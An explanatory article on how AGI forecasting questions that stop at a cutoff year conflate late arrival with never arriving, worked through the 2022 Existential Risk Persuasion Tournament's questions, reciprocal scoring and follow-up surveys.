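# AGI forecasts that stop at a cutoff year: how tournaments and prediction platforms treat late arrival and never

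## What a question with a cutoff year leaves out

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that matches humans across a wide range of mental tasks. There is no agreed test for it, so whoever collects forecasts of its arrival has to write a test into the question. Such forecasts go back at least to 1973, when the AI researcher Donald Michie reported a poll of British and American computer scientists. They estimated how many years it would take to reach computing with the intelligence of an adult human. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints the results. The latest answer on Michie's graph is "more than 50 years", at 25%. That answer includes people who expected such machines in 2050, but the graph doesn't show whether it also includes people who thought they would never arrive.

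Many later forecasts have the same gap. They stop at a set year, called the horizon, which is often 2030, 2050 or 2100. If a forecaster gives AGI a 75% chance of arriving by 2100, the remaining 25% is the beyond-horizon probability. Part of it may be for late arrival, meaning that AGI arrives after 2100. The rest is for never, meaning that AGI does not arrive at any date, whatever the reason.

### Two ways of asking

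The simplest format is a yes-or-no question with a date, such as "Will AGI exist by the end of 2050?", which forecasters answer with a probability. Question writers often ask the same question about several years at once. Rose Hadshar reports that the Forecasting Research Institute did this for 2030, 2050 and 2100 in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. On Metaculus, an online platform where thousands of people post scored forecasts, forecasters answer by dragging a slider to a number between 0.1% and 99.9%.

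The other format is a question that begins with "when". The forecaster draws a curve over a range of dates that is higher where arrival seems more likely. The asker decides whether the ends of the range are closed or open. A closed upper bound forces all of the probability inside the range, which requires forecasters to treat the event as certain to happen by the last date. An open upper bound lets them put some probability on "after the last date shown" without saying how long after. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend open bounds wherever there is even a small chance of an outcome outside the range.

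Metaculus asked when a Super Heavy booster, a rocket stage built by SpaceX, would fly. None had flown by the question's open upper bound, so it resolved as "> March 29, 2022". It would have resolved the same way if SpaceX had then cancelled the rocket. Metaculus' long-running AGI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), also has an open upper bound, at the end of 2199. In August 2025, its users' combined forecast had a median of July 2032, with 1.4% of the probability after 2199.

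### The arithmetic of the remainder

Write F(t) for the probability that AGI arrives by the end of year t. F can rise or stay level as t grows, but it cannot fall, since AGI that arrives by 2050 has also arrived by 2100. Write F(ever) for the probability that AGI arrives at some date, with no time limit. If H is the horizon, then

1 − F(H) = [F(ever) − F(H)] + [1 − F(ever)]

The left side is the beyond-horizon probability. On the right, the first bracket is the probability of late arrival and the second is the probability of never. F(ever) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and the equation holds for any value of F(ever) between F(H) and 1. Even a careful estimate of F(H) therefore can't determine how the beyond-horizon probability divides between late arrival and never.

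Suppose two forecasters, Anna and Ben, both give AGI a 75% chance of arriving by 2100. Anna is sure it will arrive by 2200. Ben thinks that if it has not arrived by 2100, it never will.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2030 | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2050 | 40% | 40% |
| AGI by 2100 | 75% | 75% |
| Not by 2100 | 25% | 25% |
| Late arrival | 25% | 0% |
| Never | 0% | 25% |

Someone who asks yes-or-no questions about 2030, 2050 and 2100 sees only the first three rows, where Anna and Ben give the same answers. A date question with an open bound at 2100 doesn't help if they agree about every year up to then, because they draw the same curve and leave the same 25% beyond its end. Their scores also match, whatever happens before 2100, because a score depends only on the answers and the outcome. To tell them apart, the asker would need to use a later year, such as 2200 (Anna says 100% and Ben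 75%), or ask directly how likely it is that AGI never arrives. Two members of the forecasting group Samotsvety come close to this pattern in the table it published in 2023. Both give 65% by 2050 and 80% by 2100, but one gives 90% by 2250 and the other names no year for 90%.

An answer with a cutoff only sets bounds on the probability of never. F(ever) is at least F(H) and at most 1, so the probability of never is between zero and 1 − F(H), the total probability beyond the horizon. For Anna and Ben, that range is 0% to 25%. Asking about more years before the horizon does not narrow it, but moving the horizon outward can, because the upper bound falls as F(H) rises.

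Müller and Bostrom also publish a vote from the AI@50 conference, held at Dartmouth College in 2006, that shows how much a cutoff can hide in practice. The organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never". If "more than 50 years" had been the last option, it would have combined these two groups, about four-fifths of respondents, and hidden the even split between them. These are counts of people, not one person's probabilities, but combining late arrival with never loses the same information in both cases.

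### How AGI could fail to arrive at any date

Several very different beliefs can lie behind a "never":

- AGI may be impossible, or beyond anything that people could build.
- A catastrophe may end technical civilisation, or humanity, before anyone builds it.
- Governments may prohibit it and keep the prohibition in force for good.
- People may lose interest, for instance because narrower systems do all they want, and never take the work up again.

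A goal may be impossible without anyone knowing it in advance. An expert's comment in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, from the survey that Müller and Bostrom ran, draws an analogy with David Hilbert's plan to mechanise mathematics, which looked far more plausible in 1900 than in 1935, after Kurt Gödel had proved his theorem. The expert does not think the theorem itself rules out AI, but offers it as an example of a barrier arising from an unexpected direction.

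The other three routes lead to AGI never arriving only if their effects are permanent. A ban that lapses after three centuries leads to late arrival, as does a war that sets research back by a few generations. Hadshar records that teams in the 2022 tournament mentioned wars that might halt progress. Such wars are a reason to doubt that AGI will arrive by the cutoff year, but the teams left open whether it would then arrive later or never. Question writers can also rule out a route through their wording. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so a "never" in that survey should not include catastrophe.

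### Why askers stop at a year

Forecasting questions usually have a cutoff year because somebody has to settle them. "Will AGI ever arrive?" could be settled as true on the day AGI arrives, but nobody could ever declare it false. Metaculus asks question writers to check whether a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively if the event happened, a test it credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. With a good definition of AGI, the "ever" question passes this test, but no real judge can see the whole future to rule out a later arrival.

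Scoring makes the problem worse. A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, and it is proper if forecasters get their best average score only by reporting what they really believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains this with the question of whether a fair die will land on six, for which the honest forecast is about 17%. Under a naive rule, the score is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. The honest forecast then averages 0.72, but a forecast of 5% averages 0.80, so forecasters do better by exaggerating. The log score, which is proper, is the logarithm of that probability. Under this rule the honest forecast does better, averaging −0.45 against −0.54 for the 5% forecast.

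The question "Will AGI ever arrive?" can resolve Yes but never No, so under the log score, forecasters who want points should all answer as close to 100% as the platform allows, even if they think AGI is impossible. For this reason, Metaculus warns question writers about questions with no clear way to resolve No. A cutoff year fixes the incentive, but only for the part of the forecast it covers. Ben and Anna each do best by honestly reporting 75%, and neither gains anything from thinking hard about the other 25%.

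Setting the cutoff as late as 2100 helps less than it seems to, because few of today's forecasters will be alive when their forecasts are scored. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance, since the questions that matter most to policy may take decades to resolve, and by then it may be too late to act. As a partial solution, the paper proposes reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting the judgments of another skilled group. According to the paper, this method can be used even for questions that nobody can ever resolve. If that is right, a tournament could ask whether AGI will ever arrive and still give forecasters a reason to take the question seriously.

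Ease of answering matters too, but it is a poor reason to leave out a question about "never", which takes a respondent perhaps a minute. Müller and Bostrom kept their questionnaire to a few questions with simple choices so that more people would reply, and they still included a "never" box beside the list of years. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that a survey by the AI researcher Oren Etzioni offered just four answers on when superintelligence would come, including "more than 25 years" and "never". *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) includes a direct question about the probability that an AI system with subjective experience "will never exist".

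The best defence of a cutoff is probably its relevance to policy. A ministry planning for the next twenty years has little need to distinguish AGI in 2150 from no AGI at all. Karger and colleagues argue that better forecasts of existential risk would be worth having even if they improved only for the next one to five years. F(H) is enough for such decisions, as long as nobody later reads 1 − F(H) as the probability that AGI never arrives.

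### Where the missing split changes the answer

This goes wrong most often with dates. If Anna and Ben agree on every year up to 2100, they have the same median arrival date, because both pass 50% well before then. Anna's average date is before 2200, but Ben has no average date because Ben puts a 25% probability on AGI never arriving. An analyst can calculate an average for Ben by dropping that 25%, but the result is the average date assuming AGI arrives.

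Müller and Bostrom similarly excluded respondents who answered "never". They asked each person for the years by which the chance of machines able to do most human jobs would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and averaged only the years given for each. This hardly mattered at 10%, where two of 170 people answered "never". At 90%, 28 people (16.5%) did, so the mean year of 2183 describes only those who named a year. The "never" answers are also a little suspect. In answer to an earlier question, 17.8% had ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", and anyone who meant that literally should have answered "never" at 10% as well, but almost none did.

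In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel for the probability that, before 2100, most panel members would agree that AGI exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert said 80%. The median year was 2050, but that forecast assumes agreement comes before 2100. Without that assumption, the probability of agreement by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 50% = 40%. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, which becomes 60%, so the even-odds year falls somewhere in the late 2050s. (This treats the medians as if they came from one person, which is only approximately fair.) The calculation is the same whether the remaining 20% means late arrival or never, but F(ever) depends on how that 20% is split between the two.

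A cutoff year does the most harm to comparisons between groups, and researchers most often compare domain experts with superforecasters. Superforecasters have a record of high accuracy on short-run questions, in most cases from the tournaments of the Good Judgment Project. Good Judgment Inc. also adds top performers from its public forecasting site, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which cites evidence that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions. That record is little direct evidence of how well they forecast AI or events as far off as 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than other participants did on the 2022 tournament questions that have since resolved.

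If superforecasters give a lower F(2100) than experts, they may think AGI less likely ever to come, or they may only expect it later. In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven domain experts who were concerned about it. The sceptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. Over the next thousand years, and for a wider set of bad outcomes that included large falls in population or well-being, the medians were 30% and 40%. The longer horizon explains only part of that convergence, because the set of outcomes was also wider. But the institute also asked by what year, "if ever", AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. On a question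 about the same event that stopped at 2100, a sceptic who expected it in 2450 would have looked the same as one who thought it would never happen.

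## The 2022 tournament question on whether Nick Bostrom will affirm AGI

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists about nuclear war, pandemics, AI and other threats to humanity. Because there was no agreed test for AGI, the institute made the philosopher Nick Bostrom the judge for question 51. Forecasters gave the probability that he would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, an influential book on the risks of advanced AI, and ran the expert survey with Müller.

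### Teams, stages and rationales

In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar counts 169 forecasters, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts in fields including AI, biological risk, nuclear risk and existential risk in general. They worked through four stages. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they first made forecasts alone and then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The institute also wanted superforecasters and experts to debate and try to persuade each other. Each team wrote a rationale summarising its members' main arguments for higher and lower numbers. Forecasters could revise their numbers until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

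Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, which had 59 questions, so each person may have spent an hour or less on a single question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that few people changed their minds, although the institute paid bonuses for persuasive rationales. In the comments on the announcement, one participant recalls often waiting more than a week for feedback, in a team of "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another commenter gives the drop-out rates as 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts, which may help explain why so few experts answered the Bostrom question.

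### Paying for forecasts about 2100

The institute can score forecasts for 2030 in the ordinary way. For long-run questions, whose answers will come too late for that, it used reciprocal scoring. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe the method, which works as follows:

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two independent teams.
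2. Both teams work on the same question, such as the probability of an event by 2100.
3. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other team.
4. The organiser compares each prediction with that median and pays a prize that shrinks as the squared distance between them grows.

If the other team's median is 75%, a prediction of 70% misses by 5 points and a prediction of 60% misses by 15, so the second prediction's squared error is nine times as large. In the version that Karger and colleagues proposed for existential risk in 2022, forecasters forecast the event themselves and also predict the other team's median. They learn within days how accurate that prediction was.

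The method relies on forecasters expecting the other team to research the question carefully, because the best way to predict its answer is then to do the same. The 2021 paper shows how this can fail, using an example in which three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They can answer zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Three answers of zero are stable, because anyone who changes their answer loses the prize, and so are three answers of 100 million. These outcomes disappear if everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the modelling, and believes that anyone who does it will reach the same figure, because the other two can then win only by doing the modelling themselves.

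Some experimental evidence supports this. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to different incentives on questions whose answers could later be checked. Forecasters rewarded for predicting other people's forecasts were as accurate as those rewarded under a standard proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with no incentive for accuracy. The experiment doesn't show that the method works for events almost eighty years away, which nobody can test yet.

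Reciprocal scoring also gives forecasters no reason to think about "never" unless somebody asks about it. The Bostrom question did not include a probability of never, so the other side had no median to predict. Anna and Ben would make the same predictions and win the same prizes. The bonuses for rationales would hardly have helped, because they rewarded arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, and those forecasts also stopped at 2100.

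An organiser could add a question about whether AGI will never arrive and score it against the other team's median, but the incentive would probably be weaker than for a date. One worry in the 2021 paper is that forecasters will ignore something they know if they expect the other team not to know it. The paper's remedy is large teams. If each of 50 opponents has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. This works for articles, but much less well for a minority conviction, such as the belief that no machine could ever match a human mind. The other team may know the argument and reject it, in which case a forecaster who finds it convincing scores better by predicting the rejection.

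A second difficulty is that forecasters need something to converge on. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a blog post about the method, describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people settle on without conferring because each expects the others to choose it. Good forecasters can reach similar figures for next year's inflation by looking at the same data. But when asked for the probability that AGI never arrives, they might converge on a round number such as 5% just as readily as on a carefully reasoned estimate.

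### Bostrom as the judge

Hadshar's table lists question 51 as the "Probability of Bostrom affirming AGI". The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 follow-up describes it as asking whether Bostrom "affirms the existence of AGI by 2030", and *When Might AI Outsmart Us?*, Henshall's 2024 article for TIME, describes it as asking when he would affirm AGI's existence. None of these published summaries gives a definition of AGI for Bostrom to apply. They also don't specify whether somebody has to ask him, whether a passing remark counts, or what happens if he dies or declines to judge.

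A good reason to use a person as the judge is that a person can look at a whole system and decide whether it counts as AGI, whereas a list of tests written in 2022 may turn out to be too easy or to include a task that nobody attempts. (The XPT's question on the date of advanced AI used a list.) But the forecast then depends on the judge's standards and willingness to speak, as well as on the technology. In March 2026, according to a copy of Bostrom's home page kept by the Longterm Wiki, Bostrom wrote that the birth of superintelligence was "presumably not very far off". That is a prediction about systems more capable than AGI, and it does not affirm that AGI exists. The rules for remarks matter because a slightly different sentence could have started an argument about whether the question had resolved.

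The rule for Bostrom's death matters most for 2100. Bostrom will turn 77 in 2050 and would have to live to 127 to give a verdict in 2100. There are at least three ways to deal with this:

- If only Bostrom's own word counts, AGI that arrives in 2095 would probably leave the answer at No, even though it arrived before the cutoff.
- If somebody else can take over as judge, the question stays close to one about AGI itself.
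- If the question becomes void when Bostrom dies, the forecasts describe only the futures in which Bostrom lives long enough to answer.

The superforecasters' median forecast rises 54.3 percentage points, from 20.5% for 2050 to 74.8% for 2100. Under the first rule, most of that increase would have to come from the two or three decades after 2050, unless the forecasters expected Bostrom to live far longer than people do now. It seems more likely that many of them treated Bostrom as a stand-in for any sensible judge.

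### The medians and the small groups behind them

Hadshar gives the medians for three groups. The last column in this table subtracts the 2100 forecast from 100%.

| Group | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Not by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27 to 32 | 1.0% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 25.2% |
| All experts | 12 to 15 | 3.0% | 45.5% | 85.0% | 15.0% |
| Domain experts | 5 | 9.0% | 46.0% | 87.0% | 13.0% |

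The number of forecasters varies because some people did not answer for every year. At most 32 of the 80 superforecasters and 15 of the 89 experts answered for any one year. The domain experts are the AI specialists, and the figures for all experts include them, so the second and third rows are not independent.

The median of five answers is the third-highest, so the 13% in the last row is one person's estimate. During the tournament, the standard deviation of the domain experts' estimates on this question rose by 207%, while the superforecasters' fell by 42%. In a group of five, one or two people changing their minds could cause such a rise. The difference between 13% and 15% therefore means very little. The difference between 25.2% and 15% is based on more people's answers, but there were still no more than 15 experts.

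Subtracting the median probability of Yes from 100% gives the median probability of No, because the forecaster in the middle of the group on one is also in the middle on the other. But if the institute had asked separately about AGI arriving late and never arriving, the medians of those two answers might not have added up to 25.2%.

Question 51 first resolves in 2030, when the institute can compare the superforecasters' 1% with the domain experts' 9%. The result will be evidence of which group forecast the near term better, but not of how either group divided its remaining probability between late arrival and never.

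### Three ways to reach No by 2100

Besides late arrival and never, Bostrom's role adds a third possibility, which is that AGI exists by 2100 but Bostrom has not affirmed it. Bostrom might also affirm AGI too early, by the standard of whoever is reading the forecast. For the superforecasters, treating the median as one person's forecast, the full equation is

25.2% = late arrival + never + unaffirmed − premature

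"Unaffirmed" is the probability that AGI exists by 2100 but Bostrom has not affirmed it. "Premature" is the probability that Bostrom has affirmed AGI by 2100 although it does not yet exist. The equation subtracts "Premature" because those cases count as Yes on the Bostrom question even though AGI arrives later or never.

If "unaffirmed" is 10 points and "premature" is zero, the probability of AGI by 2100 is 84.8%, which leaves 15.2 points for late arrival and never combined. In the extreme case, a forecaster could be certain of AGI by 2100 and still answer 75%, solely because of doubt about whether Bostrom would affirm it. The experts' remainders of 15 and 13 points have the same problem, and because they are smaller, a few points of doubt about Bostrom would make up a larger share of them.

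One team mentioned all of these possibilities in a single sentence of its rationale. Hadshar quotes the team as thinking that existential risks, slow scientific progress, unknown theoretical impossibilities or the difficulty of convincing Bostrom might make an affirmation "highly unlikely over the long term". Slow progress suggests that AGI will arrive late, while a theoretical impossibility or a permanent catastrophe suggests that it never will. If the obstacle is convincing Bostrom, AGI may already exist. The sentence doesn't indicate how much weight each reason deserves.

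Other teams' arguments are easier to place:

- One team thought that the likeliest route to No by 2050 or later was a catastrophe, not caused by AI, that set humanity back by years or decades, which belongs under late arrival. The team offered this argument alongside forecasts of 55% for 2030 and 100% for both later years, which left no remainder at all.
- Another defended forecasts of near zero for 2030, 15% to 40% for 2050 and around 70% for 2100 by pointing out that predictions about the future tend to be wildly optimistic. That is mainly a reason to expect AGI later, and it would fit a remainder of 30 points made up mostly of late arrival.
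- A third team wrote that some members expected AGI to need far more research than adding computing power, "though not impossible". The same team also mentioned an argument that humanity may be living in a simulation whose controllers would block full AI, which would be a reason for never.

Most of the arguments for lower numbers in Hadshar's extracts concern delay. They include a shortage of training data, the need for new breakthroughs and the possibility that the last 5% of the problem is much harder than the first 95%. The teams also had to explain their low forecasts for 2030 and 2050, so they would have used arguments about delay even if most of the 25.2% beyond 2100 were for never. These arguments therefore don't show that most of the 25.2% is for late arrival.

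### TIME's curve and its midpoint

Henshall's article presents the answers to question 51 as the superforecasters' view of when AGI will arrive. Its chart compares them with a survey of AI researchers and a model from the research group Epoch, and the article gives 2070 as the year by which the superforecasters thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. On this question, each superforecaster had given up to three probabilities rather than a year, so a chart of this kind needs a fitted curve to estimate the probabilities for the years in between.

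The medians depend heavily on the choice of curve. One simple curve has a constant chance of an affirmation each year from 2050 onwards, provided that none has happened yet. A yearly chance of about 2.3% takes the forecast from 20.5% in 2050 to 74.8% in 2100 and crosses 50% in 2070, which matches TIME's figure, though Henshall may have used a different curve. If the same yearly chance continues after 2100, the probability reaches 92% by 2150 and about 97% by 2200, and it keeps approaching 100%, so all the probability left over in 2100 goes to late arrival and none to never.

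An S-shaped logistic curve also passes through the superforecasters' medians for 2030, 2050 and 2100 if the fit chooses the level at which it flattens out. It crosses 50% in 2060, a decade earlier, and flattens out just above 74.8%. Almost all of the remaining probability, about 25 points, then goes to never rather than to late arrival. Both curves match the three medians, but they have opposite implications for what happens after 2100.

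To extend a fitted curve past 2100, an analyst has to assume either that the probability of AGI eventually reaches 100% or that it levels off below that. Many standard probability distributions for dates reach 100% by construction, so choosing one rules out the possibility that AGI never arrives, whatever the forecasts are. Fitting a curve to each person separately and then combining the results doesn't avoid the choice, because each person's answers also end at 2100. Ordinary wording can also imply that AGI will eventually arrive. Henshall writes that 18% of the surveyed AI researchers thought AGI "won't be reached until after 2100", which treats every outcome beyond the cutoff as late arrival.

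## The same tournament's question on the date of advanced AI

On question 44 of the XPT, a list of tests took the place of Bostrom's judgment, and forecasters gave years instead of probabilities. The institute asked when developers would have trained and tested the first publicly known AI system that met all four of these conditions, which Hadshar reproduces:

- It reliably passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges question it and try to expose it as a machine.
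- It answers questions well across diverse fields of expertise.
- It does well on interview-level problems from APPS, a standard collection of programming exercises.
- It can learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less.

A single system had to do all of this. One team expected AI to manage the question answering and the programming fairly soon, but thought meeting all four conditions together would be much harder.

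Each forecaster gave three years. The 5th percentile is the year by which the forecaster thinks such a system has a 5% chance of existing, and the 50th and 95th percentiles are the years for a 50% and a 95% chance. These are the medians for each group:

| Group | Forecasters | 5th percentile | 50th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32 to 34 | 2035 | 2060 | 2120 |
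| All experts | 23 to 24 | 2029 | 2046 | 2097 |
| Domain experts | 9 | 2029 | 2046 | 2100 |

More experts answered this question than the one about Bostrom, though nine AI specialists is still a small group. The institute took the median of each column separately, so a row may not match any one person's forecast.

### How a percentile limits "never"

A forecaster who names 2120 as the 95th percentile leaves 5% for arrival after 2120 and never arriving combined, so the probability of never can be at most 5%. A 75% chance by 2100 sets a much looser limit of 25%. A year for the 50th percentile limits the probability of never only to 50%, while a year for the 99th would limit it to 1%.

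Anyone who puts more than a 5% chance on advanced AI never arriving has no year to enter for the 95th percentile, because their probability of arrival never reaches 95%. Anna and Ben, the two imaginary forecasters, agree about every year up to 2100. Anna is sure of arrival by 2200, so if her remaining 25 percentage points are spread evenly between 2100 and 2200, her 95th percentile is about 2180. Ben's probability stops at 75%, so no year he could enter would match his forecast. The percentile question can therefore distinguish their views, unlike the questions about 2030, 2050 and 2100.

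This works only if forecasters count "never" as part of the 100%. Someone who reads "When will the first unified AI system…" may assume that there will be one. On that assumption, Ben would look for the year that covers 95% of the 75 points assigned to arrival, or about 71%, and enter a year around 2095. Ben would then look more confident than Anna that advanced AI will arrive, despite giving a one-in-four chance that it never will.

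### The team that answered "never"

At least one team ran into the limit. Hadshar quotes its high-end forecast that "the goal is never achieved", which the team gave because it thought human extinction was more than 5% likely over long periods. A 95th percentile leaves only 5% for later years and never combined, so the team had probably worked out that no year would fit.

But extinction prevents advanced AI only if it comes first. Suppose that extinction and advanced AI each have a constant chance per year, and that without the threat of extinction a forecaster's median year for advanced AI would be 2060. Extinction then has more than a 5% chance of coming first only if its yearly chance is above roughly 0.1%, which adds up to about 7% by 2100. If the forecaster's median year were 2100 instead, the threshold would be an extinction risk of about 3.6% by that year.

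The tournament's experts gave extinction by 2100 a median probability of 6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That includes extinction caused by AI, much of which would presumably happen after a system had met the four conditions. The argument for never is therefore weak for a typical expert in the tournament, whose median year was 2046, but reasonable for someone who expects advanced AI late or thinks other dangers are large.

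Question 44 could also never resolve for reasons that have little to do with whether AI becomes capable enough. The same team noted that researchers might lose interest in *Montezuma's Revenge* and use some other game. Another team doubted that anyone would try to build a system with exactly these four abilities, and thought that even the makers of a superior system might not bother to prove it could win the game. A third pointed out that an AGI might change the world so radically that nobody could run the tests. A forecaster who gave such outcomes a 6% chance would have had no 95th percentile to enter, even if certain that AI would reach the required level.

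Hadshar does not explain how the entry form recorded an answer of "never", but reports that different numbers of people gave the three percentiles. At least two superforecasters and at least one expert must have left something blank. People who gave "never" a probability above 5% and had no way to enter it would be expected to leave the 95th percentile blank, though people may also have left blanks because they ran out of time or interest. Others may have entered a very distant year. Hadshar also reports how the standard deviation of the 50th-percentile answers changed during the tournament. The institute could calculate this only from years, so anyone who gave "never" a probability above 50% either was left out of the calculation or entered a year anyway.

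A median across people hides most of this. If 32 superforecasters gave a 95th percentile, the median is midway between the 16th and 17th answers, sorted by date. The 15 people with later answers could all have entered the year 9999 and the median would still be 2120. Among the nine domain experts, four could have done the same without moving the median from 2100. The superforecasters' median therefore shows only that a little over half of those who answered gave "never" a probability below 5%, or at least entered years that imply it.

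Blank answers, by contrast, remove people from the ranking. Suppose that two superforecasters left out the 95th percentile because they gave "never" a probability above 5%. Adding them back at the late end would move the median by only one place in the order. The institute could have avoided the problem by publishing the number of forecasters who felt unable to name a year. That would directly count those who gave "never" more than 5%, which a median cannot do.

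### Why the dates came out earlier than on the Bostrom question

Comparing the two questions requires estimating the probability of advanced AI by 2050 and by 2100 from the percentile answers. In the table below, one end of each range comes from drawing a straight line between the percentiles. The other comes from assuming that, between percentiles, advanced AI has the same chance of arriving each year if it has not already arrived.

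| Group | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | Advanced AI by 2050 | Bostrom has not affirmed AGI by 2100 | No advanced AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 20.5% | 32% to 35% | 25.2% | 11% to 20% |
| All experts | 45.5% | 54% to 58% | 15.0% | just under 5% |
| Domain experts | 46.0% | 53% to 58% | 13.0% | 5% |

For both dates, every group gave advanced AI a higher probability than Bostrom's affirmation. One explanation is that the four tests are a lower bar, which is how Hadshar interprets the superforecasters' answers, taken at face value. A system could pass all four tests and still be unable to run a company or do original science, and Bostrom might well require more than the tests do.

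Two Metaculus questions give a rough idea of how much a harder bar can delay a forecast date. Hadshar rates the XPT's four tests as harder than one and easier than the other. When the tournament closed, Metaculus users' medians were 2028 for the easier question and 2040 for the harder one, 12 years apart. The superforecasters' midpoint on the Bostrom question is about 2070 if the yearly chance is constant between 2050 and 2100, or about 2077 if the cumulative probability rises in a straight line. Those dates are 10 to 17 years later than their median for advanced AI, and a difference in the bar could plausibly account for the gap.

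The format may also have contributed to the gap between the two questions. For the superforecasters, the gap is already 12 to 14 points in 2050 and does not clearly grow by 2100. If the format mattered only because it left out "never" as an answer, the gap should appear mainly in the later years, when "never" makes up more of the remaining probability, so this pattern favours the lower bar as the explanation. Asking for a year could also make people picture the arrival and so bring all their dates forward, but the tournament cannot test this because nobody forecast the same event in both formats. The two questions also drew different numbers of people, so part of the gap may come from who chose to answer.

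If the lower bar is the main reason, the two questions together say something about never that neither does alone. For any one forecaster,

P(AGI never arrives) ≤ P(no system ever meets the four conditions) + P(a system meets them, but AGI never arrives)

For a forecaster who gave an honest 95th percentile, the first term on the right is at most 5%. If this person also left 25% on the Bostrom question, no more than 5 of those 25 points can come from a catastrophe, a ban or a technical barrier that permanently stops AI short of the four tests. At least 20 points must come from late arrival, from doubts about Bostrom as a judge, or from something that permanently stops progress between the four tests and AGI. Anyone who puts most of the 25 points on never would need to explain why going from the four tests to AGI is so dangerous or so difficult. The medians don't prove that any particular superforecaster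 reasoned this way, but they make it harder to read a large probability of never into the Bostrom answers.

### The survey after the tournament

Between November 2022 and February 2023, the institute surveyed participants about AGI directly. The median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13% among 78 superforecasters, 25% among 59 experts of all kinds and 20% among 23 domain experts. The superforecasters' 13% is hard to reconcile with their tournament forecast, which gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, twenty years earlier.

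The two questions used somewhat different tests for AGI. In the survey, AGI meant that cheap AI systems could fully substitute for human labour, or that AI had transformed the world as profoundly as such systems would. A philosopher might recognise AGI in a system that is too expensive to replace most workers, or that cannot repair a roof. Far more people also answered the survey. At most 31 of its 78 superforecasters had given probabilities on the Bostrom question, and perhaps those who skipped it were more sceptical about AI.

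A separate question allows a rough check on this. In both the tournament and the survey, the institute asked for the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. Hadshar reports these medians, with the number of forecasters in brackets. The tournament row covers only people who also took the survey. The last row gives their answers on "transformative AI", which the survey defined as growth above the same threshold.

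| | Superforecasters | All experts | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth above 15% by 2100, tournament | 2.75% (34) | 16.9% (10) | 25% (5) |
| Growth above 15% by 2100, survey | 3% (78) | 10% (58) | 5% (23) |
| Transformative AI by 2070, survey | 3.8% (78) | 16% (58) | 15% (23) |

The superforecasters' answer barely changed when more than twice as many of them replied, without rewards or teammates. This suggests that their AGI forecast fell to 13% mainly because of the stricter definition, not because of the larger group or the survey's conditions. The domain experts' median fell from 25% to 5%. The five experts who answered in the tournament may have been unusually bullish, as may the five who answered the Bostrom question.

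The survey offered no incentives for accuracy, and respondents worked alone. Without reciprocal scoring, they could report views they expected few others to share, but they also had less reason to think hard. It is hard to say which way this would shift their answers.

The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 probably does not explain the low forecasts. Some respondents answered before the release and others after it, and Hadshar does not separate them. But an impressive new chatbot should have raised forecasts of AGI, if it changed them at all, so the gap between the survey and the tournament might have been wider without it.

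Some answers conflict even within the survey. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of 50% or more, yet about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that "AGI will arise within the next 50 years", meaning by the end of 2072. Among the experts, the shares were about 36% and 61%. At least about nine superforecasters and fifteen experts must have agreed with the statement while giving AGI by 2070 less than an even chance. The two extra years can hardly explain this. Some may have had a looser idea of AGI in mind when they read the statement, or taken "agree" to mean that AGI was a serious possibility.

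The growth answers are more plainly contradictory, because all three groups gave a lower median probability for growth above 15% by 2100 than by 2070, even though any such growth by 2070 would also count for 2100. The domain experts' median was 15% for 2070 and 5% for 2100. The medians could not have come out in that order if every respondent had been consistent. Respondents seem to have judged the same event more likely when the question used the phrase "transformative AI" than when it asked only about economic growth.

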